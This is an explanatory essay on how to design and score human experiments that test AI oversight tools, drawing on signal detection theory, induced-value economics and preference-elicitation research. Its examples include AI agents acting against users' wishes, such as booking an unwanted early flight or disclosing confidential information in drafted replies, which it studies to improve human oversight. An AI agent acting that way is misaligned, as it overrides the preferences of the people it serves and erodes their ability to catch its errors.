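# Assigned versus genuine preferences in human studies of AI oversight tools

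## What an oversight study measures and where its preferences come from

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering email, paying bills or booking travel, and chooses many of the steps itself. People usually give short instructions, so the agent has to fill in much of what they want, and it can finish a task in a way they would have refused. Developers therefore build oversight tools, which help a person check what an AI has done or is about to do. Examples include action logs, summaries, warnings and approval prompts. To test these tools, researchers show participants a series of agent actions, some of which go against a user's wishes, and count how many of those the participants catch.

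An experiment like this needs user preferences that the agent could violate. For example, an agent might book a 6:40 a.m. flight for a user who dislikes early departures, and a participant must say whether the booking is acceptable. The researcher could give every participant the same written profile, which says that they dislike flights before nine, would pay up to $60 to avoid one, and do not mind a stopover. These are assigned preferences, which the researcher stipulates and asks participants to apply. Alternatively, the researcher could ask participants how they like to fly, have the agent book for each of them on that basis, and ask whether they would take the flight. This version uses genuine preferences, which are what participants actually want apart from the study's instructions.

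The participant's task differs a good deal between the two versions, even though the screen can look the same. A participant with a profile compares a departure time with a line of text, while one judging for herself has to decide whether 6:40 is bad enough to refuse when the fare is $80 lower. With a profile, the researcher knows which bookings are wrong before anyone sees them. Without one, the researcher has to learn this from participants, who may not have decided themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that users in a formative study of people checking a computer-use agent had a "subjective and changing sense of correctness".

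### How researchers score detection

A misaligned action is an AI action that goes against the preferences it was meant to serve. The answer key is the researcher's record of which actions count as misaligned. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, and human annotators made its key by labelling individual actions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) instead count as a failure any departure from the user's expectations about how the agent should do the work. They point out that an agent can pass its developer's evaluation and still fail the person who delegated the task. The 6:40 flight could be such a case, since the city and day are right and the ticket is valid.

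Given a key, two proportions describe a participant's answers. The hit rate is the share of misaligned actions that the participant flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of aligned actions that the participant wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since someone who objects to every booking has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas, combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

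d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the participant flags good and bad bookings equally often.

Suppose Ruth and Omar each review 40 bookings, of which 20 are misaligned. Ruth flags 18 of the misaligned bookings and 6 of the acceptable ones. Her hit rate is 0.90 and her false-alarm rate is 0.30, so her d′ is 1.282 − (−0.524), or about 1.81. (WISE's online statistics tutorial *Signal Detection* uses the same pair of rates.) Omar flags 14 misaligned bookings and 2 acceptable ones, for rates of 0.70 and 0.10, and his d′ is 0.524 − (−1.282), which is also about 1.81. Omar tells good bookings from bad as well as Ruth does, but a study that reported only hit rates would put her 20 percentage points ahead. He is less inclined to flag a booking, and the criterion, c = −½[z(hit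 rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures this difference. It is −0.38 for Ruth and +0.38 for Omar.

Short tests often produce a rate of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the number of items, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5/21, or 0.976. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this correction to checking AI-assisted work.

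Interfaces can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had one of four kinds of AI help based on outputs that were correct 70% of the time. With the three designs that included a recommendation, people needed less evidence before saying yes. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between designs. Hits in this experiment were correctly spotted themes rather than caught AI errors, so the result applies to oversight only by analogy. It is still a good reason to distrust a tool evaluation that reports hits but not false alarms.

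How ready a person ought to be to object depends on what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution* gives the rule for the threshold with the highest expected value, which in the terms used here is:

β* = [P(aligned) / P(misaligned)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If one booking in ten is misaligned and the two sums on the right are equal, β* is 9. The participant should then object only when what she sees is at least nine times as likely if the booking is misaligned as if it is acceptable. A miss matters more to a traveller who would have to get up at four in the morning, which lowers β*. A participant reading about somebody else's dislike of early flights has no such stake unless the researcher creates one. The hit rate could therefore differ between the two versions of the flight study even if d′ were the same in both.

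### Whose preferences, and what follows from the answer

Whether the participant's answer has real consequences is easy to confuse with where the preferences come from, but the two vary independently. The flight study can therefore take any of four forms, with assigned or genuine preferences and with or without real consequences.

| | Hypothetical consequences | Real consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned preferences** | The participant applies a profile to an imaginary booking | The participant applies a profile and earns money for each correct judgement |
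| **Genuine preferences** | The participant says whether she would accept an imaginary booking | The participant will take the flight she accepts |

An experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) used almost entirely assigned preferences and largely hypothetical consequences. Its 248 participants supervised an agent on six set tasks, including booking a flight from London to Amsterdam that "must be a morning flight". The bookings were simulated, and the researchers scored them against a sequence of actions they had defined as correct. Participants had a small financial stake, earning five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

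The trust ratings from this experiment also show why both rates matter. Among participants who could not edit the agent's plan, 3% to 21% distrusted each of the three plans the researchers had graded as flawed, and 3% to 19% distrusted each of the three sound ones. Both sets average about 13%, which would put d′ near zero. Some of the trust in the flawed plans was arguably reasonable, though, because one of them still led to the right result 78% of the time in the fully automatic condition.

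Assigned preferences can also carry real payoffs. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a study of how people communicate what they want, pairs of online workers played a flight-booking game as customer and assistant. The customer received randomly drawn likes and dislikes over eight features of a flight, such as carrier and price, and was told to pretend they were real. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20. Every 25 points paid a bonus of 20 cents. The bonus gave customers good reason to take the invented preferences seriously, but they did not have to take the flights. The paper proposes studying people's real preferences as a next step.

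Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, combined genuine preferences with hypothetical consequences. They gave each of 300 people one of six invented situations, such as receiving a message from your mother asking about work when your files contain confidential company information. Participants wrote their own reply, read one by an AI agent, and said which they preferred. The researchers didn't mention privacy until after this, when they asked how harmful each disclosure in the agent's reply would be. Each person's ratings determined which disclosures counted as harmful for that person. 48% of participants preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% when counting only those who preferred the agent's reply, and to 55.0% when also counting those who thought both were good.

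A vignette, a short description of an invented situation to which participants respond, does not necessarily involve an assigned preference. In this design, the mother and the message were fictional, but participants made their own judgement of harm. Other vignettes also stipulate the character's wishes ("Maria hates early flights; should she accept this one?"), so knowing that a study used vignettes is not enough to determine whose preferences it measured.

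Genuine preferences and real consequences are the hardest combination to arrange in a study. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, after interviews of under ten minutes about what each person wanted to trade and at what price. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs of the market, a weaker model represented some of the participants. It earned about $2.68 less per item when selling and paid about $2.45 more when buying, yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed). Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in these mixed runs, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

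This is limited evidence about oversight because the employees could not step in during the trading, and nobody asked them to flag bad deals. The model comparison also came from runs whose deals Anthropic never carried out, although participants did not know which run was real when they gave their ratings.

### Why a factual key largely avoids the problem

Some errors do not depend on the user's preferences. A ticket for the wrong date is wrong under any preference profile, and a software defect makes a program fail regardless of what the reviewer prefers. When the answer key records errors of this kind, researchers lose little by telling participants to look for mistakes, because the instruction does not replace a personal standard that varies between users.

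Correct answers are harder to establish for value judgements. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions whether a stable correct answer exists for unfair outputs, using the example of a hiring system whose provider and human overseer may interpret fairness differently. A personal preference, such as a dislike of early flights, falls between factual questions and value judgements, because a researcher can't check it against outside facts but can ask the person who holds it.

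*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a useful contrast because its answer key was factual throughout. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each one 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, a constructed language. Domain experts verified the answers. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

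The extra guidance did not help. Participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, people were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. The guidance was mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the guidance's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

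GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. A participant who accepted all of them would have scored 75% and caught none of the 12 errors, so accuracy in the low seventies is very little evidence of how well participants detected errors. An earlier experiment shows the same limitation. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes how 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, on four problems each. Their accuracy was 71%, below the model's 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong.

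A factual answer key removes doubt about whose standard the participants were applying, because the right answer on a point of evidence law did not depend on what they wanted. It does not guarantee that they made an effort. In the earlier experiment, the researchers told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, and this had no significant effect on accuracy. The bonus was a weak test of motivation, though, because it depended on whether an AI imitating the participant's questioning improved by ten percentage points, and no participant earned it.

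### Three claims a study might make

Whether assigned preferences give valid results depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The conclusion might be an absolute detection rate, such as that people catch 60% of misaligned bookings. It might be a tool effect, which is the change in detection rate that an oversight tool produces compared with another tool or none. For example, a summary might raise the rate by 20 percentage points over an action log. Or the researcher might want to conclude only that the summary is the better tool. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compares several designs of an assistant that warns people about manipulation by a chatbot, and measures how often people flag turns that the researchers scripted to be manipulative. A developer choosing between the designs needs the ranking, but a regulator deciding whether human review is an adequate safeguard needs the absolute rate.

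These claims can fail separately. Let G₁ and G₂ be the hit rates that people would achieve with two tools when judging by their own wishes, and let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts by which a study with assigned profiles overstates them. The tool effect in the assigned study is then

(G₁ + b₁) − (G₂ + b₂) = (G₁ − G₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

The absolute rates are right only if b₁ and b₂ are each close to zero. The tool effect is right as long as the two biases are equal, and the ranking is right unless the difference between them is large enough to reverse the order. Suppose people judging for themselves would catch 55% of misaligned bookings with the summary and 35% with the log. An assigned study that found 80% and 60% would overstate both detection rates by 25 points but get the tool effect right. A study that found 80% and 75% would still rank the summary first but would show an advantage of 5 points instead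 of 20, and one that found 80% and 85% would wrongly rank the log first.

Equal biases are not a safe default assumption, partly because the same gain in sensitivity (d′) raises the hit rate less when the hit rate is already high. Suppose a tool raises d′ by 0.5 and leaves false alarms unchanged. A hit rate of 50% would rise to 69%, but a hit rate of 90% would rise only to 96%. A written profile that makes misaligned bookings easy to spot would therefore shrink the tool's apparent benefit, even if the tool raised sensitivity equally in both groups.

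Which tool works better can also depend on whether preferences are assigned or genuine. A summary that lists the departure time, fare and number of stops suits a participant whose profile mentions only those three things. A real traveller may care about a tight connection or a distant airport, which the full log includes but the summary leaves out. The summary could therefore do better than the full log with assigned preferences and worse with genuine ones. Only an experiment that tests the same tools with both kinds of preferences would show this.

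## Assigning preferences by paying for them

A participant who reads in a profile that she dislikes early flights has no particular reason to avoid them. Experimental economists faced a similar difficulty when they built laboratory markets, because they needed to know the buyers' and sellers' values. Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called his solution induced-value theory. The experimenter creates an induced value by paying participants according to a stated schedule, whereas participants bring home-grown values with them. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, counts the theory among the principles that have defined experimental economics ever since.

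Suppose Ana can buy a plastic token, and the experimenter has promised to pay her $7 for it afterwards. If she buys at price p she earns 7 − p, and if she doesn't buy she earns nothing. For any utility function u that rises with money,

u(7 − p) > u(0) exactly when p < 7

So she should buy at $6.50 and refuse at $7.50, whether she is rich or poor and whatever she thinks of plastic tokens. The experimenter knows what the token is worth to her before she chooses. If she turns it down at $5, she has either made a mistake or cared about something other than the money.

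In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) answered the concern that value assigned by payment is artificial by arguing that shares, bonds and even banknotes work the same way, since people want them for what they can claim with them.

### Smith's conditions

The token is worth exactly $7 to Ana only under certain conditions, which Smith brought together in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Cox and Sadiraj note in *Incentives* that Smith credited three of them (saliency, dominance and privacy) to the economist Louis Wilde.

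Nonsatiation means that the participant always prefers more of the reward to less, if she gives up nothing by choosing. Money usually meets this condition. Saliency means that the reward depends on what she does and that she understands how. Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods* that a fee for turning up is not salient, because she gets it whatever she chooses.

Dominance means that the reward outweighs her other reasons for choosing one way or another, such as boredom or the effort of thinking. Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, writes the requirement as

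v₀ > vₐ + δ

where v₀ is the reward for the best choice, vₐ is the reward for an alternative, and δ is the subjective cost of making the best choice instead of the alternative. If Ana would give up ten cents to avoid some arithmetic, and the arithmetic would earn her an extra five, the experimenter has lost control of her choice. Nobody has an objective measure of δ. Harrison therefore recommends that experimenters report the range of values for which their design would still work.

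Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs, which keeps envy, generosity and the wish to come first out of their decisions. Cox and Sadiraj describe a type of laboratory market in which all the gains should go to whichever side has fewer units to trade. Prices moved less readily to that outcome when the experimenters made everyone's values and costs public.

Smith also discusses parallelism, the proposition that laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory where similar conditions prevail. An experimenter can know Ana's value without assuming parallelism, but anyone applying a result about Ana to a traveller who is booking her own holiday, and who has no card with a number on it, must assume it.

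### Induced and home-grown values compared

Economists have used induced values to investigate hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do or pay and what they do or pay when the choice has real consequences. This bias matters a good deal in contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. If people exaggerate in these surveys, they could be misreporting a value they already have or forming a different value because nothing is at stake. Induced values rule out the second explanation because the experimenter sets the value.

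Murphy, Stevens and Yadav (2010), in *A Comparison of Induced Value and Home-Grown Value Experiments*, used the same method to test induced and home-grown values with the same participants, for a private good, a public good and a publicly provided private good. They found no hypothetical bias with induced values. With home-grown values, hypothetical payments were roughly double actual ones for all three goods. Because the same people took part in both tests, differences between people can't explain the result. A related dissertation, *Hypothetical bias in contingent valuation*, also tested whether uncertainty about an induced value would produce the bias, and found no relationship.

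Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2011), in *Do people always pay less than they say*, found a similar split in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the good is worth to you, because bidding more changes the outcome only when you win at a price above that value, and bidding less changes it only when you miss a chance to buy below that value.

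In the induced-value part, 108 students in Paris and Lyon bid in groups of nine for an unnamed good. Each had a private resale value between 24 and 84 units of experimental currency, and over nine rounds each student held every value once. The 36 students in the paid condition kept their profits, while the other 72 received a flat €10. Total bids were 102% to 107% of the assigned values in the paid groups and 98% to 112% in the unpaid groups, and bidding did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

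The unpaid bids seem to have been noisier. A group's total fell within 10% of the correct figure in 75% of the paid rounds but only 53% of the unpaid ones. This noise may not matter to an economist estimating average demand, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. But in a detection study, errors in either direction lower d′, whether they are missed misaligned bookings or false alarms.

In the home-grown part, 36 students in Paris bid to "adopt" a dolphin through a donation to the conservation charity WWF. Half of them would have to pay if they won, and the other half bid hypothetically. The hypothetical bids averaged €17.43 and the real bids €2.98. Of the 90 hypothetical bids, 43 exceeded the bidder's earnings from the session, and none of the real bids did.

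Some of the gap may come from real bids that were too low. Of the 90 real bids, 24 were zero, and Jacquemet and colleagues suspected that some students bid zero because they refused to take part, not because the dolphin was worth nothing to them. They ran another session in which 18 students could sit out any auction. These students sat out 37 of 90 times and bid zero only once. This shows that people will sit out if they can, but not that they value the dolphin, since someone indifferent to dolphins would sit out too. Jacquemet and colleagues accept that the students who sat out could have valued it at any amount, including zero.

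Vossler and McKee (2006), in *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, used votes instead of auctions. Each of 264 students at the University of Tennessee received a card stating what a proposal would be worth to them if it passed. They voted on four proposals, each with a different style of question. Some students faced real payments and others hypothetical ones. Some were given an exact value between $1.50 and $9.50, and others only a $2 range. The simplest format was a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost. Among students with exact values, 6.9% of those facing real payments and 8.1% of those facing hypothetical ones voted against their own interest in this format. Vossler and McKee found no significant difference between real and hypothetical payment in any format. They also cite an earlier experiment by Taylor and colleagues, which found error rates of 16.1% for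 real votes and 16.8% for hypothetical ones.

Each group answering the more complicated questions had only around 30 to 40 students. In one of these formats, 50% of paid students and 33% of unpaid students with exact values did not give the best answer, and even that difference could have been due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large hypothetical bias with induced values but weak evidence against a modest one.

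There are exceptions on both sides. Jacquemet and colleagues cite an auction experiment by Cherry and colleagues that found the bias with induced values, although only four bids caused it. They also cite a study by Ehmke, Lusk and List of home-grown values for bottled water, in which Americans overstated what they would pay, while participants in China and Niger tended, if anything, to understate it.

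### What assignment removes

Vossler and McKee divide answering a survey question into two steps, forming a value and then reporting it. If people report an assigned value about as well without payment as with it, the exaggeration found with goods they must value for themselves probably arises while they are forming the value. Vossler and McKee suggest that people may spend less time on a hypothetical decision or draw on different information.

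This inference is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than whether people had to form a value. Paying for dolphins gives people a chance to look generous, unlike paying for an abstract token. Students could also win money in the token auctions, whereas they were asked to spend it in the dolphin auction. Either difference could contribute to the bias. Value formation best fits the pattern, but the experimenters did not isolate it.

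Assigned preferences are therefore well suited to testing an oversight mechanism. If a participant knows that an early departure costs her $60 and still accepts the wrong flight, the summary or log may not have made the departure time clear. But they are a poor way to learn how people behave when they must work out what they want. A traveller who has never decided how much money her sleep is worth has to do so before she can judge the booking, and what she wants may change in the process.

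Hypothetical bias can also distort the results of the obvious alternative, asking people about their own preferences with nothing at stake. Suppose a participant says she would pay $100 to avoid an early flight but would actually pay only $50, the same two-to-one ratio that Murphy and colleagues found. When the agent books the 6:40 a.m. flight to save her $80, she flags it and the researcher records a caught misaligned action, even though she would have bought that ticket herself if she were spending her own money.

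### Mistakes that look like preferences

Assigning a value also lets the researcher recognise errors. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) tested a standard method for finding out what people think an object is worth. They gave each student a card that could be exchanged for $2 and asked them to name a selling price. The experimenters then drew a price at random. If it was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the card at the drawn price. Otherwise the student redeemed the card for $2.

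The best price to name is $2. A student who asks for $3 and sees a draw of $2.50 keeps a card worth $2 when she could have had $2.50. A student who asks for $1 and sees a draw of $1.50 has to sell the card for less than it is worth. Yet the prices students named did not reveal the $2 value, and they had features that other researchers often treat as evidence of unusual preferences. Cason and Plott attributed this to students misunderstanding the procedure. They argued that many students acted as though they would receive the price they named, in which case asking for more than $2 would make sense.

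If the object had been a coffee mug, nobody could have seen the mistake, because a student who asks for $3 might value the mug at $3. Cason and Plott conclude that researchers should not read choices as preferences without qualification.

Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the mispricing. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) examines whether such mistakes explain the tendency of people to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The effect remained strong even among participants who priced an object of known value correctly and could calculate their payoffs. An object of known value therefore helps to separate odd-looking choices that are mistakes from those that are not.

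The voting experiment shows how much error can otherwise go unseen. Vossler and McKee found that 8.7% of students departed from the best answer in the yes-or-no format. When students rated ten possible costs on a scale from "Definitely Yes" to "Definitely No", more than three-quarters departed from the best answer for at least one cost. In the yes-or-no votes, students erred more often when value and cost were close: 15.3% erred when the two were 50 cents apart, compared with 5.6% when the gap was more than a dollar.

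The flight study has the same ambiguity. If a participant judging by her own preferences accepts the 6:40 departure, she may not mind the time, or she may have missed it in a long log. A researcher evaluating the log needs to know which. If the study instead assigns her a value that makes the booking bad, accepting it is an error, though the researcher may still have to ask whether she overlooked the time or misjudged the trade-off.

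### A payment rule for the flight study

In the flight study's profile, avoiding a departure before nine is worth $60 and a stopover does not matter. A researcher could induce these preferences with the following rule. For each trip, the participant starts with $340 in experimental money. She pays the fare, loses another $60 if the plane leaves before nine, and loses nothing for a stopover. If she refuses the agent's booking, she gets a 9:30 nonstop flight for $240. At the end, the researcher converts what she has left into real money at one cent per experimental dollar.

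| Agent's booking | Left if she accepts | Left if she refuses | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:40 nonstop, $160 | $120 | $100 | Accept |
| 6:40 nonstop, $185 | $95 | $100 | Refuse |
| 6:40 nonstop, $200 | $80 | $100 | Refuse |
| 11:00 with a stopover, $220 | $120 | $100 | Accept |

She earns more by accepting an early flight only if 340 − F − 60 > 340 − 240, where F is its fare. F must therefore be below $180, more than $60 cheaper than the alternative, as the profile requires. The rule also settles a case the written profile might leave unclear. A participant who reads "dislikes flights before nine" could reasonably flag every 6:40 departure, but under the payment rule the $160 ticket is a good booking.

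The reward depends on her choices, and she can keep her payoffs private. Dominance is harder to secure. Accepting the $185 flight by mistake costs her only five cents, so the calculation may not be worth her effort. The effort of checking the log is a bigger problem. Suppose one booking in ten is misaligned and each miss costs 20 cents. Perfect checking would earn her an average of two cents more per booking than accepting everything. If each check takes 30 seconds, that comes to $2.40 an hour, and a sensible participant might stop reading the log. A rate of ten cents per experimental dollar would raise this to $24 an hour. The researcher could recover some of the expense by lowering the starting $340, since that amount doesn't affect which answer is better.

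A flat bonus for each correct judgement is simpler, and *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* used fixed rewards and penalties of this sort in its flight-booking game. A flat bonus gives participants a reason to be accurate, but they lose the same amount for a five-dollar misjudgement as for a fifty-dollar one, so it does not induce the strength of preference that the profile describes.

### The unpaid profile

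Most of Smith's conditions fail if the researcher hands out the same profile and pays everyone a fixed fee. Nonsatiation doesn't apply, because the task offers no reward that the participant could want more of. The fee isn't salient, because she receives it however she judges the bookings. It also can't dominate her other motives, which may include finishing early, pleasing the researcher and following her own taste in flights. Privacy is easy to arrange but does little good when there are no payoffs to keep private.

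Role play without payment can still be informative. Smith thought people may enjoy earning make-believe profits, in which case the game itself motivates them to act on their assigned values. He expected the results to depend more on the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task than they would with payment. Harrison calls Smith's conditions sufficient for a valid experiment, so an experiment that doesn't meet them can still give the right answer. In the token auctions and the votes, for example, the unpaid students on average followed their assigned values about as well as the paid ones.

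But those students had an easier task than an overseer, because their value was a single number and they didn't have to search a record of an agent's actions to find out what was on offer. Evidence on whether payment improves performance is mixed. Cox and Sadiraj cite a review of 74 studies in which incentives raised average performance in 22, made no difference in 28 and lowered it in 9. They also cite a later review that found improvements mainly in studies of judgement and decision-making, the kind of work that checking bookings involves.

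Fitzgerald raises a further problem for comparing tools. The usual test for hypothetical bias checks whether average answers differ between real and hypothetical stakes, but it doesn't show whether the stakes change the effect of a treatment. A long action log takes more effort to read than a short summary, so participants with no money at stake might skim the log and still read the summary. Without payment, the summary would then look better relative to the log than it would if participants had a reason to read both.

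## Finding out what participants actually value

In a study of genuine preferences, the researcher must find out what each participant wants, because she doesn't assign them a profile. She can ask participants directly, give them rating scales, have them choose between pairs of options, or have them name a price with real money at stake. These methods sometimes give different answers for the same person.

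### Asking people to say what they want

The simplest method is to ask the participant to describe how she likes to fly. Her answer may include conditions that no questionnaire would have covered, such as minding an early start only on workdays. But people leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets an extremely long layover that she hadn't thought to rule out.

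In an online experiment with 267 adults in the United States, they tested how much such instructions convey. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still available to them, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would pick lotteries on their behalf, and then they made 13 similar choices. The researchers gave one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's earlier choices and another copy her written instructions, and each copy predicted her later choices. Participants had a reason to take care, because their bonus came from a lottery that either they or one of the agents had picked.

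The copy with the earlier choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, a small but statistically significant difference. A copy given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time. Two earlier choices worked as well as the instructions if the choices came from the harder questions. When Claude wrote the instructions from the participant's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. This suggests that written instructions can convey most of the information in the choices, but that people struggle to put it into words. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of participants chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than chance.

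On the easy questions, where one lottery was usually plainly better, accuracy was 99% for the choices and 95% for the instructions. On the other questions, it was between 66% and 70%. A researcher who builds an answer key from either source can therefore expect to get the obvious cases right but many of the close ones wrong. The exact figures may not apply to travel, because it is probably easier to write "I hate early flights" than to describe one's attitude to risk.

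### Rating scales and questionnaires

Researchers might use a rating scale, where participants indicate from 0 to 100 how much they mind leaving before 9 a.m. They can also use a value questionnaire, which covers broader aims such as comfort or saving money. Both methods are quick and produce numbers that are easy to compare. But if a participant rates comfort 80 and saving money 70, the researcher still doesn't know whether she would pay $60 to sleep later.

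People's ratings can also be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of the kind that developers use to train AI models on human feedback. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. For these pairs, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 17% were more than 30 points apart.

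Ghafouri and colleagues think some of these people had no real view, since there is little to prefer in a greeting. Others may have weighed competing considerations differently each time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive. These explanations are based on the researchers' own reading of 44 cases, and inattention may account for some of those cases.

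They also list signs that a preference is genuine: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person chooses and fits her related attitudes. But repeating a question can't reveal every problem. If one traveller takes "comfort" to mean legroom and another takes it to mean sleep, both may answer consistently while rating different things.

Participants who compare two options don't have to turn a feeling into a number. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the aesthetic qualities of images by rating them and by comparing pairs. In at least 14 of 15 groups of judgements, the experts agreed with one another more when comparing pairs. This suggests that rating scales add noise of their own, although agreement is not the goal in a preference study, since travellers can legitimately disagree about flights.

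### Fitting a model to repeated choices

The researcher could instead show the participant many pairs of flights and ask which she would take. A common way to analyse the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and treats the option with the higher score as the likelier choice. If the score is a weighted sum of the flight's features, then for flights A and B

ln[P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

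Here A_F and B_F are the two flights' values on feature F, such as the fare in dollars, and β_F is the weight the participant gives to that feature. Software finds the weights that make her actual choices most probable.

Suppose the participant's weights are −0.05 for each dollar of fare and −3 for leaving before nine. Leaving before nine is then as bad for her as paying 3/0.05 = $60 more. If the alternative is a 9:30 flight for $240, the model predicts that she would take the 6:40 flight 73% of the time at $160, 50% of the time at $180 and 27% of the time at $200. The researcher learns how much a later start is worth to her without asking for a figure, and which choices are nearly even for her. The predictions will be misleading if the model omits something she cares about, such as the distance to the airport, or if her weights change.

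*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's choices and weights change. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session contained 60 choices, including six cases that appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

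On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent on the two cases in which seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. A study that asks each question only once could record one of these departures in its answer key by mistake.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often each person's models made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to 60 noisy choices would disagree somewhat even if nobody's views had changed, so the decline over time is better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself. The 153 people who were less stable than the median on both measures were also harder to predict. Individually fitted models had an error rate 16 percentage points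 higher for them than for the 147 people who were stable on both.

Some participants relied more heavily on a few facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show whether these participants were settling on a considered view or getting tired. Few people have ever had to allocate a kidney, and preferences about departure times are probably steadier among people who fly every month.

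### Naming a price with real money at stake

Economists often measure what people value by asking them to name a price and letting the answer affect what they receive. The standard method is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which is incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do best by answering truthfully. The students in Cason and Plott's experiment used the seller version, but the buyer version would suit the flight study better.

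Suppose a participant holds a real ticket for the 6:40 flight and states the most she would pay to switch to the 9:30. The researcher then draws a random price between $0 and $100. If the price is at or below the amount she stated, she pays it and switches. Otherwise, she pays nothing and keeps the early flight.

If the switch is worth $60 to her, she should say $60. If she says $80 and the draw is $70, she pays $70 for something worth $60. If she says $40 and the draw is $50, she misses a switch that would have left her $10 better off. Her figure decides whether she switches but not how much she pays, so she gains nothing by bidding low.

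The penalty for a careless answer is small, though. If every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely and the switch is worth v dollars to her, stating s instead costs her an average of

(s − v)² / 200

dollars. An answer that is $20 out costs her $2, and one that is $10 out costs 50 cents. She therefore has little reason to think hard about whether her limit is $50 or $60. Many people also misunderstand the procedure, as Cason and Plott found. The researcher must be able to deliver what participants are pricing as well, which is harder with airline tickets than with mugs.

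### Whether there is a preference to find

All four methods assume that the participant has a preference before anyone asks about it. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. His main evidence is that people reverse their preferences when researchers change the type of question.

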